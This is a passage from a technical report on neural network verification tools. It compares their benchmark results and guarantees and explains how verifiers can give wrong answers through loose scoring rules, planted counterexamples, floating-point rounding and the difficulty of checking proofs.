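| Satellite-style attitude control | supervised learning | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Single pendulum | behaviour cloning | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s |
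| Double pendulum, less robust | behaviour cloning | unknown | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Airplane | behaviour cloning | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |

The two navigation controllers differ only in training. Both are the same size and must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. Standard training adjusts the network at individual states, while robust training adjusts it on a set of states around each one. Robust training cut CORA's verification time by a factor of about 180 and let CROWN-Reach divide the starting set into 25 pieces instead of 640. As with the Lyapunov controllers of Shi and colleagues, the training method can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool.

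The cart-pole is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, making 500 decisions. CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the volume of the original set of starting states.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Under this assumption, the single pendulum violates its requirement. The other three tools proved that the pendulum meets the requirement when the controller acts every 0.05 seconds. All the verdicts can be right because the two kinds of controller timing produce different closed loops.

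ARCH-COMP has no standard problem format like VNN-LIB. The organisers distribute the equations of motion as program code and the requirements as plain text. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a common format that would also specify how the controller connects to the plant and how often it acts.

### Which tool gives which guarantee

The table lists the competition tools and three tools from earlier sections. The guarantees apply to the methods and don't account for bugs or rounding errors. NNV and nnenum use *star sets*, which describe a set of values by linear constraints and a linear transformation. Star sets can represent the possible outputs of a ReLU network exactly if the tool splits them often enough.

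| Tool | Main method | Guarantee | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound | sound; complete for ReLU networks with exhaustive splitting | open |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, mixed-integer solver, branch and bound | sound and complete by design | open |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | sound; complete for ReLU networks | open |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds, logic solver that learns from failed cases | sound and complete | open |
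| Marabou | simplex method, case splits | sound and complete | open; several steps with chained copies |
| nnenum | star sets | sound; complete for ReLU networks | open |
| NNV | star sets | sound; one mode for large networks is only probabilistic | both |
| CORA | zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes | sound | both |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds, Taylor models | sound | closed |
| JuliaReach | zonotopes, Taylor models | sound | closed |
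| immrax | interval and linear bounds | sound for continuous feedback | closed |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | valid counterexamples, but no proofs | open |
| ε-ProVe | sampling, input splitting | holds with high confidence | open |
| COOL-MC | probabilistic model checking | covers the whole of a finite model | closed |

The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the running times of verification tools on reinforcement learning policies. The policies are ReLU networks for ACAS Xu, Dubins Rejoin, Cartpole and Lunar Lander, and the property checked is that small sensor errors don't change the chosen action. On ACAS Xu, many tools took about the same time. On the other tasks, tools based on bound propagation were consistently faster than exact solvers as the number of properties grew. α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, a toolbox written in Julia, scaled best.

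This ranking doesn't hold for every policy. The exact solver Gurobi's results on the two-layer CMARS networks were an exception. The survey compares tools only on single decisions, because they share no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification. For debugging a policy, Marzari and colleagues recommend solvers that return concrete counterexamples, even if those solvers are slower.

### How a verifier can be wrong

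VNN-COMP accepts a tool's report that a property holds unless somebody finds a counterexample. SobolBox openly relies on this rule. It samples the network, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if these outputs are safe. Its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound", but they earned SobolBox a full score on LinearizeNN, the same as tools with real proofs. Under the scoring rules, reporting that a property holds raises a tool's expected score whenever the probability that it holds is above 94%.

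A false proof would probably also go unnoticed in the benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image classifier, because its designers removed most images for which an attack could find a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. On CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, ACT proved only 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT's 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition cannot confirm them.

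SoundnessBench addresses this problem with counterexamples that its designers planted in the networks and made hard for ordinary searches to find. If a tool reports a proof for a problem with a planted counterexample, the proof must be wrong. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of the 60 problems and found counterexamples for 45, but gave a wrong answer for the remaining one. Vibecheck proved 14 and found 39 counterexamples, with no wrong answers. CORA also gave no wrong answers, but it found none of the counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

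Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, in which the order of additions can change the result. For example, in single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 is therefore 0 when added in that order, but 1 if the two large numbers are added first. The errors in a trained network are usually far smaller, but they can determine whether an output very close to its limit exceeds it.

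Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so a true property could be judged false. Suppose a network outputs y = x for x between 0 and 0.99995, and y must stay below 1. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.00005 passes as a counterexample. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output is outside the unwanted range by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that reported a proof lose none.

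Tools can therefore still earn points for contradictory answers about the same property. On a new cruise control benchmark with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was counted as both true and false.

PyRAT accounts for rounding only when it runs on a CPU, and in 2026 its team chose a machine with a GPU. A project could also prove a slightly stricter limit than it needs, with a margin larger than any possible rounding difference between the verified and the deployed network. Bak and Tran's method for ACAS Xu avoids the problem if the aircraft uses the same implementation of the network, because it runs the network itself on every rounded input.

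A counterexample can be checked by running the network, but checking a proof takes more work. A proof about a ReLU network can list cases and show a contradiction in each. For example, to prove that the introduction's y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) stays below 0.6 when x is between 0 and 1, suppose y could be 0.6 or more. If x is at most 0.5, then y = 0.5 − x, so x would have to be −0.1 or less. If x is at least 0.5, then y = x − 0.5, so x would have to be 1.1 or more. Neither is between 0 and 1. A small separate program can check these steps without repeating the search that found them, so only that program has to be free of bugs.

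For real networks, such proofs can be extremely large. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2026), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, shrink them by removing facts that the verifier derived but didn't need for its conclusion. Their best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP.

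A proof checker confirms the answer to the query it receives. It would not have caught the incorrectly encoded Aurora property, or the states that DITL's code left out of its check, because in both cases the query was wrong.
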